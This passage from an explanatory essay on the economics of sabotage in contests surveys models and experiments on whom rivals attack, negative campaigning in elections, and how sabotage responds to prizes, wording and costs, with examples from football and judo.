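| Firm | Effort | Sabotage done | Sabotage suffered | Final output | Chance of winning | Costs | Expected payoff |
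|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 33% | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| B | 16 | 8 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 33% | 10 | 23.3 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 33% | 10 | 23.3 |

A is the best firm but earns the least. Its low costs lead it to do more work than its rivals, but their sabotage cancels out the extra work, which A still has to pay for. Without sabotage, and if luck followed a normal distribution, A would win about 39% of the time and earn about £28 million on average, compared with £23 million for each of the others.

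If all three could earn £22 million elsewhere, only A would leave, and the government would have to buy its engine from one of the weaker firms. Münster shows that a tournament can in this way be certain to choose one of the least able candidates. The organiser could keep A by paying every firm to take part, but B and C would then be paid for something they would have done anyway. Ability doesn't always lower a contestant's payoff. If the cost of effort rises steeply enough, a strong contestant does little more work than a weak one and keeps the benefit of its lower costs.

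The chances stay exactly equal only if the contestants are not too different. In a version of this example that Münster solves, a single strong firm, A, loses its whole advantage as long as the costs of its two rivals, B and C, are no more than 1.6 times its own. Beyond that, B and C direct all their sabotage at A, and A still has the best chance of winning. With two strong firms and one weak one, the chances stay equal as long as the weak firm's costs are no more than 2.5 times those of the strong firms.

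Some contestants attract attacks because they are easy to harm. A new employee, for example, depends on colleagues for information. Münster finds that when sabotage lowers some contestants' scores more than others', those who cope best with it are the most likely to win, and they may not be the best at the job. He suggests this could help explain why psychologists find both unusually conscientious people and unassertive people among the victims of workplace bullying.

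### Good producers and good saboteurs

In Münster's model, A suffers because its rivals can choose whom to attack. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also finds that more able members of an organisation face more attacks and that the most able may not have the best chance of promotion. But one mechanism in his model works even with only two contestants.

In this model, effort and sabotage draw on the same budget, and sabotage has diminishing returns. Suppose two managers each have ten hours. Anna adds 5 points to her output per hour of effort and has no talent for sabotage. Ben adds 4 points per hour of effort, but he can destroy 16√s points of Anna's output in s hours. Ben should stop sabotaging after four hours, because beyond that point sabotage destroys points more slowly than his effort adds them. He destroys 32 points in those four hours and spends the other six on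 effort. Anna finishes with 50 − 32 = 18 points and Ben with 6 × 4 = 24, so Ben is more likely to win the promotion.

If Ben were worse at his job, he would give up less by sabotaging Anna and would do more of it. Sabotage depends on comparative advantage, meaning how good each person is at work relative to sabotage. Someone who excels at both may draw fewer attacks than a good worker who is a poor saboteur. Münster notes that in Chen's model, unlike his own, the contestant with the highest expected output is not always the one who suffers most. The result also depends on work and sabotage sharing a budget. If Ben could pay someone else to sabotage Anna, his own skill at work would not affect how much sabotage he bought.

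### Holding back

Contestants who expect sabotage often put in less effort, which economists call the discouragement effect. Suppose three equal firms compete in two rounds for £90 million. A firm can spend £5 million on extra work in the first round to gain a lead that raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth £9 million. If its rivals can then use sabotage to bring everyone's chances back to a third, the firm has wasted its £5 million.

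Gürtler and Münster's *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* analyses a three-player contest with sabotage. In the final round, the leader suffers the most sabotage, provided the others can still catch up. The danger is greatest for a contestant with a small lead, while a lead that nobody can overturn is safe because attacking it would be pointless. Players who start level therefore do no work in the first round. They don't sabotage each other in that round either, so a lack of early sabotage does not mean that sabotage has no effect.

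Weak players are not always safe from sabotage. If the players differ from the start, they may concentrate their first-round sabotage on an underdog. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that this can eliminate the underdog early.

Contestants can also disguise their strength. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Junichiro Ishida in which players know their own ability but not their rivals'. Very able players who reveal their ability early are sabotaged more, so they have a reason to seem ordinary at first. In another model, being sabotaged is psychologically painful, and players may help their rivals or even damage their own work in the early rounds to avoid becoming targets. Male bowerbirds face a similar problem. They build decorated structures called bowers to attract females, and they wreck one another's. When a researcher added an unusually large number of berries to some bowers, other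 males did more damage to them.

People respond in much the same way in the laboratory. In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) ran three-person contests in which players could see who was ahead before the last stage. Players sabotaged the leaders more heavily, and because they expected this, they worked less in the early stages. An organiser can reduce the problem by keeping the interim standings secret, so that nobody knows whom to attack. Münster recommends separating contestants because people who rarely work together are less likely to know who their strongest rival is.

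### Favourites and underdogs in the laboratory

The experiment by Harbring and colleagues shows whom people attack when they know their rivals' abilities from the start. Ninety students played in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. Before any sabotage, favourites paid 1 for each unit of effort and underdogs paid 1.4. In each round, players first decided whether to raise each rival's costs, then chose their own effort. A spinning wheel picked the winner, with each player's chance proportional to their effort. The instructions never used the word "sabotage", and victims could not always tell who had attacked them.

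The students used sabotage much less often than in the equilibrium, where everyone attacks both rivals every time, and how often they used it depended on the rival. The table shows how often they used each opportunity.

| Group | Underdog attacks favourite | Underdog attacks underdog | Favourite attacks favourite | Favourite attacks underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite, two underdogs | 73.7% | 66.8% | – | 49.8% |
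| Two favourites, one underdog | 49.5% | – | 61.2% | 54.5% |
| Three favourites | – | – | 48.0% | – |

A lone favourite suffered more sabotage than the underdogs in its group (74% against 58%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the underdogs attacked the favourite only slightly more often than they attacked each other, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the gap arose because the favourite attacked less than the underdogs did. In groups with two favourites, the favourites seemed to concentrate their attacks on each other, although the evidence is weak.

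An underdog facing two favourites attacked them much less than underdogs attacked a lone favourite. Harbring and colleagues think such underdogs gave up. The targeting formula suggests that giving up was partly sensible. The gain from an attack is proportional to the attacker's chance of winning as well as the victim's, so a contestant who is unlikely to win has little reason to attack anyone. With these costs and no sabotage, an underdog should win about 26% of the time against one favourite and another underdog, but only 18% against two favourites.

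Sabotage did not equalise the chances. The lone favourite won 43% of its contests, while each underdog won 28%. In theory, the favourite would have won 47% if nobody had used sabotage. This doesn't contradict Münster, whose result requires players to adjust their sabotage in small steps and move it freely between rivals. Here each attack was all or nothing, and a player could attack both rivals instead of choosing between them.

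Another 90 students played the same contests but learned who had sabotaged them. Victims retaliated in the next round, and sabotage became less common in groups that mixed favourites and underdogs. Pairs of favourites used 39% of their opportunities for sabotage, compared with 58% when saboteurs weren't identified, and pairs of underdogs used 49%, compared with 70%. The underdogs now attacked a lone favourite significantly more often than each other (56% against 42%). Fear of retaliation can therefore reduce sabotage while protecting the strongest contestant less than the others.

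### Favourites and underdogs in German football

Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, looked for the same behaviour in 765 matches from Germany's top football division between 2005 and 2008. They used betting odds to measure how unequal the teams were, a team's share of the successful tackles to measure effort, and its share of the fouls to measure sabotage. Favourites relied more on tackles and underdogs more on fouls, and matches between unequal teams were less intense overall.

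A football team has only one opponent, so it cannot choose its target. The explanation is closer to Chen's. A good team gains more from playing well, and if playing well leaves less time or energy for fouls, the weaker team will commit more of them. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2012) finds a similar pattern in judo. A weaker football team may also foul more because it usually spends more time without the ball and has more chances to foul. The results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence of deliberate sabotage than the laboratory choices.

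### Attacking a team's weakest member

The advice to attack the strongest can fail when the contestants are teams. Gürtler (2005), in *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, finds that all the sabotage goes to the opposing team's weaker member. He gives an example in which two members contribute $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their team produces

$$\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}+k\,x_1x_2$$

The square roots give each member's work diminishing returns, and the last term makes each member's work increase the value of the other's. Suppose the strong member contributes 5, the weak member contributes 2, and k is 0.1. Taking one unit from the strong member lowers the team's output by 0.44, but taking it from the weak member lowers output by 0.91. The weak member's last unit was more productive on its own, and losing it also reduces the value of the other member's work by more.

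The result that the weakest member is the best target depends on sabotage removing a fixed amount, such as a day of the victim's time. If sabotage instead destroys a fifth of the victim's contribution, the team loses 0.44 when the victim is the strong member and 0.35 when it is the weak one, so the saboteur does better by attacking the strong member.

### The strongest player as saboteur

In the knockout contest of Amegashie and Runkel, the strongest player can be the only saboteur. Four players value the prize differently, and each can interfere only in the other semi-final, by helping its weaker player. The player who exerts more effort always wins, as in an all-pay auction. In such a final, the player who values the prize more expects to earn the difference between the two valuations, and the other expects only a small payment for reaching the final.

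Suppose the prize is worth £100 million to player 1, £70 million to player 2, £50 million to player 3 and £40 million to player 4. Player 1 meets player 3 in one semi-final, while players 2 and 4 meet in the other. Player 1 expects £30 million from a final against player 2 and £60 million from one against player 4. Without help, player 4 nearly always loses, because she has almost nothing to gain from reaching the final. In the model, player 1 should spend about £3.6 million to make a place in the final worth more to player 4. Player 4 then wins her semi-final about 79% of the time, and player 1's expected payoff rises from £30 million to about £42 million.

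The other players have no good reason to copy player 1's sabotage. Player 4 expects to gain the same amount from a final against any opponent, and player 3 is too weak to gain from her own semi-final. Player 2 would rather face player 3 than player 1, but giving player 3 a real chance would take more sabotage than it is worth. With a different draw for the semi-finals, nobody uses sabotage.

This model reverses only who attacks, since player 1 still targets the most dangerous opponent she could meet. If the rules let players sabotage their current opponent, player 3 would have a reason to attack player 1.

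### When refusing to sabotage helps

Contestants may not have to answer sabotage with sabotage. *When sabotage fails* (Klunover, 2021) shows that players who refuse to sabotage can be more likely to win a knockout tournament than players who are willing to. Its model, first set out in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, pairs one player of each type in each semi-final, and all four are equally good at productive work.

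As in the earlier match between a hawk and a dove, fixed damage makes the dove poorer but doesn't improve the hawk's chances. In one example with a prize worth 80, each hawk that reaches the final spends about 0.67 on sabotage.

| Opponent in the final | What a dove expects from the final | What a hawk expects from the final |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 20 | 19.3 |
| Hawk | 18 | 17.3 |

A dove has slightly more to gain from the final than a hawk does, whoever the opponent is, so it tries slightly harder to get there. The hawk would be better off if it could commit to not sabotaging in the final, but once there it has no reason to keep that promise.

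The dove's advantage is tiny. In the 2020 version of the paper, the dove wins this tournament 53.4% of the time, but that number does not satisfy the paper's equations, which give about 50.9%. In the paper's other example, the figure is 50.5%. Even this small advantage depends on sabotage doing a fixed amount of damage, which the dove can make up for at a constant cost. If the damage is proportional, the hawk can win most of its matches.

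## Negative campaigning in elections

Negative campaigning is easier to study than most sabotage, which is usually hidden. Candidates attack each other on television, usually legally, and researchers can count the advertisements. In other ways an election is much like the engine contest. Candidates spend money they can't get back, the office is a prize of more or less fixed size, and a candidate's output is the support they have on election day.

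One difference is that the voters who pick the winner can also see who is attacking, and some will hold it against the attacker. Political scientists call this backlash.

### Winning the undecided or driving off supporters

*Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) divides voters into each candidate's supporters and the undecided. According to *A little bit nasty, some of the time* (Fletcher and Slutsky, 2011), the model assumes that positive messages win over undecided voters, with diminishing returns. Attacks turn some of the target's supporters into undecided voters, but also put off some of the attacker's own. Each candidate wants the largest possible lead in votes.

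In a simple version, candidate A starts with 50% of voters, B has 40%, and 10% are undecided. Each candidate divides one unit of money between positive messages, e, and attacks, s. The undecided split in proportion to positive spending. A unit of attack drives off a fraction b of the target's supporters and a fraction d of the attacker's own, and these voters stay at home. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the candidates' initial support and u is the undecided share, A's final lead is

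$$u\,\frac{e_A-e_B}{e_A+e_B} + v_A(1-d\,s_A-b\,s_B) - v_B(1-b\,s_A-d\,s_B)$$

One more unit of attack adds $b v_B - d v_A$ to A's lead, and one more unit of positive messages adds $2u e_B/(e_A+e_B)^2$. A moves money between the two until these are equal, and B does the same. Dividing B's condition by A's gives

$$\frac{e_A}{e_B} = \frac{b v_A - d v_B}{b v_B - d v_A}$$

If A is ahead, the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom, so A runs the more positive campaign. A has fewer opposing supporters to drive off and more of its own to lose. Skaperdas and Grofman prove the same result under more general assumptions.

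In the table, an attack that uses a candidate's whole budget drives off 30% of the target's supporters, and only the backlash changes.

| Attacker's own supporters lost (d) | A's spending on attack | B's spending on attack | Voters driven off | A's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 67% | 17% | 8.1 |
| 10% | 32% | 57% | 16% | 8.2 |
| 15% | 1% | 51% | 11% | 8.8 |

B spends most of its budget on sabotage in every row, while a moderate backlash almost stops A from attacking. If neither candidate attacked, A would win by 10 points, so attacking helps B a little but doesn't change the winner.

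### What backlash adds to the cost

The unit cost of sabotage, $c_s$, includes the expense of the act and any punishment. Backlash is separate and reduces the attacker's output, so cheaper advertising doesn't lessen it. In the example, even free attack advertisements would make A lose ground if they drove away more than 24% of A's supporters, while the threshold for B is 37.5%. A fine would be the same for both candidates, but backlash does more harm to the candidate with more supporters.

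Candidates can avoid some of the backlash against negative campaigning if someone else attacks their opponent. Since 2002, American law has required candidates to say in their advertisements that they approve them, which makes it harder to escape blame. In 2010, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision removed restrictions on campaign advertising by outside groups. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, by Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, cites studies that found that attacks by these groups cause less backlash. In the 2016 presidential campaign, a little over 55% of the television advertisements released by the Clinton and Trump campaigns were negative. After the Democratic convention, one outside group attacked Trump in 14 of its 15 advertisements, and another attacked Clinton in 11 of its 13.

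In a preliminary draft, Fletcher and Slutsky find that candidates attack more when attacks make voters very angry. In their own model, the candidate with the better reputation wins outright, however small the gap, and both candidates also care about their reputations for their own sake. Each wants to be just negative enough to finish ahead, so usually no pair of fixed plans is stable and the candidates randomise. A candidate will risk voters' anger only if a slightly harsher campaign is quite likely to turn defeat into victory, which is the case when the rival is also attacking a lot. The result depends on the rule that even the smallest lead wins. In the simpler model above, where every vote counts equally, backlash reduces attacks.

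### Three candidates

Now suppose A has 45% of voters, B has 35%, C has 10%, and the rest are undecided. An attack still drives off up to 30% of the target's supporters and 10% of the attacker's own. If B spends everything on attacking A, A loses 13.5 points and B loses 3.5. If B attacks C instead, C loses only 3 points and B still loses 3.5. A also does better attacking B than C. Skaperdas and Grofman find that no candidate attacks the weaker of two opponents, so every attack is either by or against the front-runner. This matches the usual advice to target the strongest rival, and adds that backlash can leave a candidate worse off for attacking a weak one.

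In the model, a candidate who is far behind uses only positive messages. If the trailing candidate, C, spent everything on attacking A, A's support would fall to 31.5% and B would win, with C still in last place.

Glazer (1998), in *Strategic Positioning and Campaigning*, objects that in the model an extreme party could grow almost as large as a major party before anyone attacked it. He thinks a major party considers where campaigning will win over the most voters, not just which rival has the most. A small party far from the mainstream is safe because few of its voters would switch. If it moves towards the centre, it becomes worth campaigning against and may lose votes, even if no voter dislikes its new position.

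### Weak character and moderate policies

Skaperdas and Grofman do not say what the messages are about. Harrington and Hess (1996), in *A Spatial Theory of Positive and Negative Campaigning*, assume voters care about policy and about personal attributes such as competence. Positive messages make a candidate's policies look closer to what voters want, and attacks make the opponent's look further away. They find that the candidate with the less attractive personal attributes runs the more negative campaign, and illustrate this with the 1988 American presidential election.

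In *Negative Campaigning in a Probabilistic Voting Model*, Brueckner and Lee (2013) point out that if the decisive voter likes the two candidates equally, the one with the weaker character must have the more appealing policies. Suppose this voter's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from their own view. The weaker character, W, is at distance 1, and the stronger, S, is at distance 2. If W moves 0.1 closer, the voter's dislike of W's policies falls from 1 to 0.81, a gain of 0.19 for W. If W instead pushes S 0.1 further away, the voter's dislike of S's policies rises from 4 to 4.41, a gain of 0.41, so W does better to attack. S does better to stay positive, because S gains 0.39 by moving closer and only 0.21 by pushing W away.

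Brueckner and Lee again find that the more centrist candidate attacks more, using a different model in which chance also affects each vote. They know of no study that directly tests this. More evidence supports the link between attacking and being behind. Galasso and colleagues cite research in which candidates are more likely to attack if they trail in the polls, have less money, face an incumbent or are in a close race. Banda (2021), in *Reexamining the Effects of Electoral Competition on Negative Advertising*, confirms the effect of close races in 374 American campaigns for senator or governor between 2000 and 2018, and finds that the effect depends on whether a candidate is the incumbent.

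### More candidates, fewer attacks

An attack is less useful to the attacker when other rivals share the benefit, as Konrad argued for lobbying. American general elections are a poor test of this because nearly all have two serious candidates. *Negative Advertising and Political Competition* (Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, 2016) instead studies non-presidential primaries from 2000 to 2008, in which members of the same party compete for its nomination and the number of candidates varies. Negative advertisements were more than twice as likely to air in two-candidate races as in larger ones, and attacks became less common as the number of candidates grew.

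The number of candidates was not randomly assigned, so two-person primaries may be more bitter for other reasons. However, the result holds after controlling for features of the race, the candidates and the advertisements. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a viable third party could reduce attack advertising in the United States.

Galasso and colleagues tested the mechanism in the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, an Italian town of about 55,000 people. One challenger, Armando Lamberti, let them randomise his door-to-door campaign. Volunteers promoted his plans in 18 precincts, criticised the incumbent's record on waste, taxes and debt in another 18, and did not visit the remaining 19. The third main candidate, who was neither attacker nor target, won 27.6% of the vote where Lamberti's message was positive and 31.3% where it was negative.

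The gain of 3.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although it falls to 2.7 after adjusting for earlier voting patterns. The source of the votes is less clear. The incumbent lost only 0.4 points and Lamberti 0.8, and neither loss is statistically significant. Taken at face value, about 2.5 points came from minor candidates, a shift the theory does not explain. Lamberti also finished a distant third, so some voters who turned against the incumbent may have chosen the challenger with a better chance of winning.

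To rule out such tactical voting, Galasso and colleagues asked 2,971 people to vote in an imaginary town. Actors played candidates with similar backgrounds and no party ideology. One challenger gave either a positive speech, a calm attack on the incumbent, or an aggressive version of the same attack. The other candidates stayed positive.

| Challenger's speech | Challenger's vote, two candidates | Challenger's vote, three candidates | Incumbent's vote, three candidates | Third candidate's vote |
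|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| Calm attack | 46% | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| Aggressive attack | 33% | 15% | 31% | 54% |

With three candidates, the attacker lost about half his votes, and the third candidate gained more than the attacker lost. The incumbent's vote also fell slightly, but that could be due to chance. People who saw an attack thought the attacker would make a worse mayor and was more extreme.

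In the experiment, the attack backfired even when there were only two candidates. If this were typical, attacking would never help a candidate, so the experiment probably exaggerates backlash. The voters had no loyalties and no previous reason to be unhappy with the incumbent, and they could not abstain.

### Whether attacks work

A 2007 meta-analysis by Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner pooled the results of earlier studies. As Galasso and colleagues report, it found no reliable evidence that negative campaigns win votes or reduce turnout, though they may be easier to remember. In a field experiment by Kevin Arceneaux and David Nickerson, canvassing influenced voters, but it made little difference whether the message was positive or negative.

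These findings are roughly what the theory predicts, though they look bad for the consultants who recommend attacks. If a candidate divides money well between attacks and positive messages, the last pound spent on each gains the same number of votes. A study that compares the two should then find little difference, even if a campaign that gave up attacks entirely would do much worse. If trailing candidates attack more, attackers will also often lose for reasons unrelated to their advertisements.

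The evidence on turnout is also mixed. A 1994 experiment by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues found that attack advertisements reduced people's intention to vote by 5%, while later studies found no effect or an increase. In Raphaël Soubeyran's 2009 model of attack and defence, the effect of attacks on turnout depends on how sensitive voters are to each, which may partly explain the disagreement. In the two-candidate example with a 10% backlash, attacks drive off 16% of voters. If an all-out attack drove off 25% of the target's supporters instead of 30%, that share would fall to about 8%, because the candidates would also attack less.

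### Money and stakes

In that example, the best amount of positive spending does not depend on the size of the budget, so if both candidates' budgets grow by a fifth, all the extra money goes into attacks. Attacks then make up 43% of A's spending instead of 32%, and 64% of B's instead of 57%. The result is this extreme because each additional attack does as much damage as the last.

Lagziel, Raveh and Zhang (2025), in *Do campaign contributions fuel political sabotage?*, assume that returns diminish for both positive and negative messages. In their model, candidates first build their own support, and beyond a certain point they put a growing share of their money into attacks. To test this, they matched donations to about 3.5 million television advertisements for 564 candidates in elections for state governor from 2002 to 2020. When donations in the preceding week were one standard deviation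 higher, campaigns were about 7% more negative. The effect was stronger in evenly matched races.

Attacking may also help candidates raise more money. Lagziel and colleagues therefore use only the variation in donations predicted by state contribution limits and donations to the candidate's party as a whole. This works if party-wide donations affect a candidate's tone only through the candidate's own funds. A scandal in the other party could violate this assumption by bringing in money across the country and giving candidates something to attack.

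A bigger prize also seems to make campaigns more negative. Lagziel, Lehrer and Raveh (2024), in *Resource Windfalls and Political Sabotage*, argue that oil wealth makes a governorship more valuable to both honest politicians, who have plans to fund, and corrupt ones. They measured windfalls by combining each state's oil reserves with changes in the world oil price, then compared them with the tone of 5.2 million advertisements. A windfall one standard deviation larger made campaigns about 10% more negative. In their model, returns to attacks diminish more slowly than returns to positive messages, so attacks make up a larger share of campaigning as the prize grows.

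Most governors' campaigns are still more positive than negative on the measure used in both studies. That measure counts advertisements that contrast two candidates as non-negative. Gandhi and colleagues, however, put the negative share of political advertising at over 80%. Whether attacks dominate therefore depends partly on the campaigns studied and on what counts as an attack.

### When an attack tells the truth

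An attack on an engine makes the engine worse, but an attack on a candidate changes only what voters believe, and if the accusation is true, it may help them choose better. Suppose voters think A would be worth 10 to them in office and B would be worth 7, but B knows that A takes bribes and would be worth only 4. If B says nothing, voters elect A and get 4, whereas if B exposes A, they elect B and get 7. The attack lowers A's output, measured in votes, but leaves the public better off by 3, minus the cost of the campaign.

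If the accusation is false, the same attack replaces A, a candidate worth 10, with one worth 7. A's abilities are intact, but the public loses the use of them. If voters believe every such accusation, attacks help them on average only when more than half of the accusations are true.

The strongest case for attacks comes from Mattias Polborn and David Yi's 2006 model, because in it voters can learn unfavourable facts about a candidate only from the opponent. As Brueckner and Lee describe it, a candidate runs a positive campaign if they have something good to reveal about themselves or if the opponent has no serious weakness. Voters can therefore treat a positive campaign as a mildly good sign about the opponent. If attacks were banned, they could no longer draw that inference.

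True attacks can still mislead voters by changing the subject. In *Campaign Rhetoric and the Hide-&-Seek Game* (Bhattacharya, 2016), campaigns determine which candidate the public discusses. If one candidate promotes themselves and their opponent attacks them, voters learn about the first candidate's quality. A low-quality candidate may therefore attack to avoid attention.

Some attacks contain almost no information. Before the 1997 British election, the Conservatives ran an advertisement showing the Labour leader, Tony Blair, with demonic eyes, which Chowdhury and Gürtler give as an example of political sabotage. Backlash discourages some attacks of this kind. Research cited by Galasso and colleagues finds that backlash is more likely when voters consider an attack inappropriate, such as one about an opponent's family or religion. But in their imaginary town, the attacker also lost votes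 by giving a calm speech about the incumbent's policy mistakes, so backlash can deter useful criticism too.

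## Does sabotage follow prizes and costs? Experiments and sport

Most of the models predict more sabotage when the prize grows and when sabotage costs less. Campaign data allow only a rough test of this, because nobody knows exactly what a governorship is worth to a candidate or what an attack costs. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize and the costs and records every act of sabotage.

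### A bigger prize in the laboratory

In *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005) had groups of four compete for prizes. In some groups, another player acted as the employer and chose the prizes. According to Amegashie, both effort and sabotage rose with the winner's prize. But a larger winner's prize also raised the group's total pay, so either could have caused the increase. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that players sabotaged more often when the employer had chosen low prizes than when the rules imposed them.

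Harbring and Irlenbusch separated the two in a 2011 experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*. (The judo and Spanish football studies below have the same main title.) Each group had one employer and three workers, who stayed together for 30 rounds. The employer chose a total wage of 300 or 600 talers, the experiment's currency, and separately chose the prize V, the gap between the winner's pay and the losers'. Each worker then chose effort e, which cost e²/70, and sabotage s, which cost s²/20. Each unit of effort added a point to the worker's own output, and each unit of sabotage took a point from each rival's output. Luck could raise or lower each output by up to 60 points.

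In equilibrium, one more unit of either activity raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. Setting V/120 equal to the cost of the next unit, which is 2e/70 for effort and 2s/20 for sabotage, gives

$$e = \frac{7V}{24} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{V}{12}$$

The table compares these predictions with what the students did. The observed values come from the experiment's regression estimates, for a round halfway through the session with neutral wording and the lower total wage.

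| Prize (V) | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted sabotage | Observed sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 48 | 14 | 28 | 4 | 9.4 |
| 96 | 28 | 34 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 144 | 42 | 38 | 12 | 11.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 42 | 16 | 13.2 |

Sabotage rose with the prize, but only about half as fast as predicted. It was above the equilibrium level when the prize was small and below it when the prize was large.

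Mistakes could explain some of the excess sabotage. Workers couldn't choose less than zero, so when the prediction is zero, every mistake raises the average. But mistakes can't explain why sabotage fell below the prediction at the two largest prizes. Workers could choose any amount up to 50, so random choices would average 25 and raise sabotage at every prize in the table. Reluctance to harm others is a more likely reason for the shortfall, or perhaps dislike of risk.

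Sabotage did not account for most of workers' spending at any prize. At the largest prize, the average worker's choices would cost about 25 talers for effort and 9 for sabotage, so sabotage took about a quarter of spending, close to the predicted 22%. Sabotage still did a lot of damage. Raising the prize from zero to 192 should have added 24 points to each worker's output, but it added only about 6.

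At 200 talers to the euro, the largest prize was worth only 96 cents a round. The experiment is good evidence that sabotage rises with the prize, but we can't infer from it how much people would sabotage each other for a promotion worth thousands of euros, or how much the risk of dismissal would restrain them.

Theory also predicts less sabotage in larger contests. *How many winners are good to have?* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2008) found that the number of contestants had almost no effect. As Chowdhury and Gürtler explain, each act of sabotage in this experiment hit all the saboteur's rivals at once, so no rival gained from an attack on another. The result is therefore not evidence against Konrad's argument that other rivals share the benefit of an attack.

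### Wording and conversation

In the neutral version of the 2011 experiment, workers chose "numbers A and B", and the instructions didn't mention sabotage. Other groups read instructions about an employer, employees, work and "sabotage". In a third set of groups, the employer and workers could send text messages that all four of them could read.

| | Neutral wording | Workplace wording | Text messages |
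|---|---|---|---|
| Average sabotage | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Average sabotage with equal pay | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Average sabotage with a prize | 11.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Average output | 15.4 | 20.8 | 34.7 |
| Employers' choices that were equal pay | 29% | 29% | 60% |

Harbring and Irlenbusch conclude that calling sabotage by its name reduces it, and suggest this may be why company codes of conduct cover uncooperative behaviour at such length. But the wording made the most difference when workers had nothing to win. When there was a prize, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a drop that could be due to chance. The workplace version also changed several words at once, so the effect may not come from the word "sabotage".

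Text messages reduced sabotage more, partly because they changed how employers paid workers. Employers and workers used them to agree on high, equal wages in return for high output, and employers offered such wages almost half the time. Even after adjusting for the pay scheme, sabotage was about 3.5 units lower than without messages. In the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to lose, the messages no longer reduced sabotage.

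With the higher total wage, workers put in about nine more units of effort but did not reduce their sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that extra effort rewards a generous employer and also helps the worker win, while giving up sabotage would make the worker less likely to win.

Employers seem to have understood that prizes could encourage sabotage. They offered a prize about 85% of the time when the experimenters made sabotage impossible, compared with 59% when it was possible.

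### Marking down a rival's work

In these experiments, workers only chose numbers. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, gave 160 students real work. Working in groups of eight, they spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted every rival's envelopes and rated the quality of one, and a US Postal Service letter carrier independently did the same for every student.

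Students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some sessions, the best performer also won $25. Only a supervisor's assessment decided the winner in some of these prize sessions. In the others, rivals' assessments also counted, so students could improve their chances by marking each other down. The table shows averages per student.

| | No bonus | $25 bonus, supervisor decides | $25 bonus, rivals' marks count |
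|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes made | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Quality-adjusted output, by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Quality-adjusted output, by rivals | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

With no bonus, students marked each other slightly generously. When there was a bonus and the marks they gave each other counted, they undervalued a rival's output by about two envelopes. They also made about 2.5 fewer envelopes than when only the supervisor's assessment counted. The bonus increased output when sabotage was impossible and reduced it when sabotage was possible.

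The false marks lowered a student's recorded output but destroyed no envelopes, so all the lost production came from students doing less work. This discouragement effect was larger than the markdown itself.

Carpenter and colleagues think the students worked less because they expected unfair marks. When rivals' marks counted, only 60% of students expected an accurate report, and the fall in quality-adjusted output disappears after adjusting for this expectation. However, the students reported their expectations after they had finished working, so some may have expected low marks because they knew their work was poor.

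Sabotage was free in this experiment, so a student who cared only about money should have reported that every rival had made nothing. Only 9 of about 280 reported counts were zero, although more than half were inaccurate. Most students probably were reluctant to lie on moral grounds, or thought that a smaller lie was easier to justify. They also distorted quality ratings more often than counts, since quality is partly a matter of opinion.

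Students marked rivals down somewhat even when the marks they gave had no effect on the bonus. This looks more like spite than sabotage, and a bigger prize might not affect spite in the same way it affects sabotage.

Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, found the same problem in an experiment with professional vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. They varied the gap between the winner's pay and the others' while keeping the group's total pay the same. When an impartial expert judged the work, a larger gap led workers to pack more, though less carefully. When the workers judged each other, a larger gap led to many more false counts and unfair quality ratings, which offset the gain in productivity.

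The packers then chose between two pay schemes they had tried. Nearly all preferred the more unequal one when an expert judged their work, but most preferred the more equal one when their peers did. They still avoided large gaps when Dugar and Kamei raised the total prize money. Lazear argued that narrower pay gaps can benefit the employer, and this experiment suggests that workers may want them too.

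### When sabotage gets cheaper

The experiments described so far provide more evidence about prizes than about costs. In the 2011 experiment, for example, every worker faced the same cost of sabotage throughout. One cost that researchers have varied is the risk of retaliation, which is greater when the same people meet again.

In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had people compete at a real task, against either the same opponent every time or changing opponents. Those who kept the same opponent chose sabotage less often, which is consistent with fear of retaliation. But when they did choose sabotage, they did more of it, possibly because some pairs avoided sabotage while others repeatedly retaliated. Less-able participants also performed worse against a fixed opponent, so an organiser who relies on the threat of retaliation to reduce sabotage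 may also reduce their performance.

Judo offers a more direct test. Referees penalise fighters for "shido", which includes moves meant only to hinder an opponent's attack. From 2009, a fighter could commit one such offence without a penalty. Loukas Balafoutas, Florian Lindner and Matthias Sutter treated these offences as sabotage and compared the 2007 and 2009 world championships. Amegashie reports that, over 1,422 fights, they found a considerable increase in these offences after the rule change.

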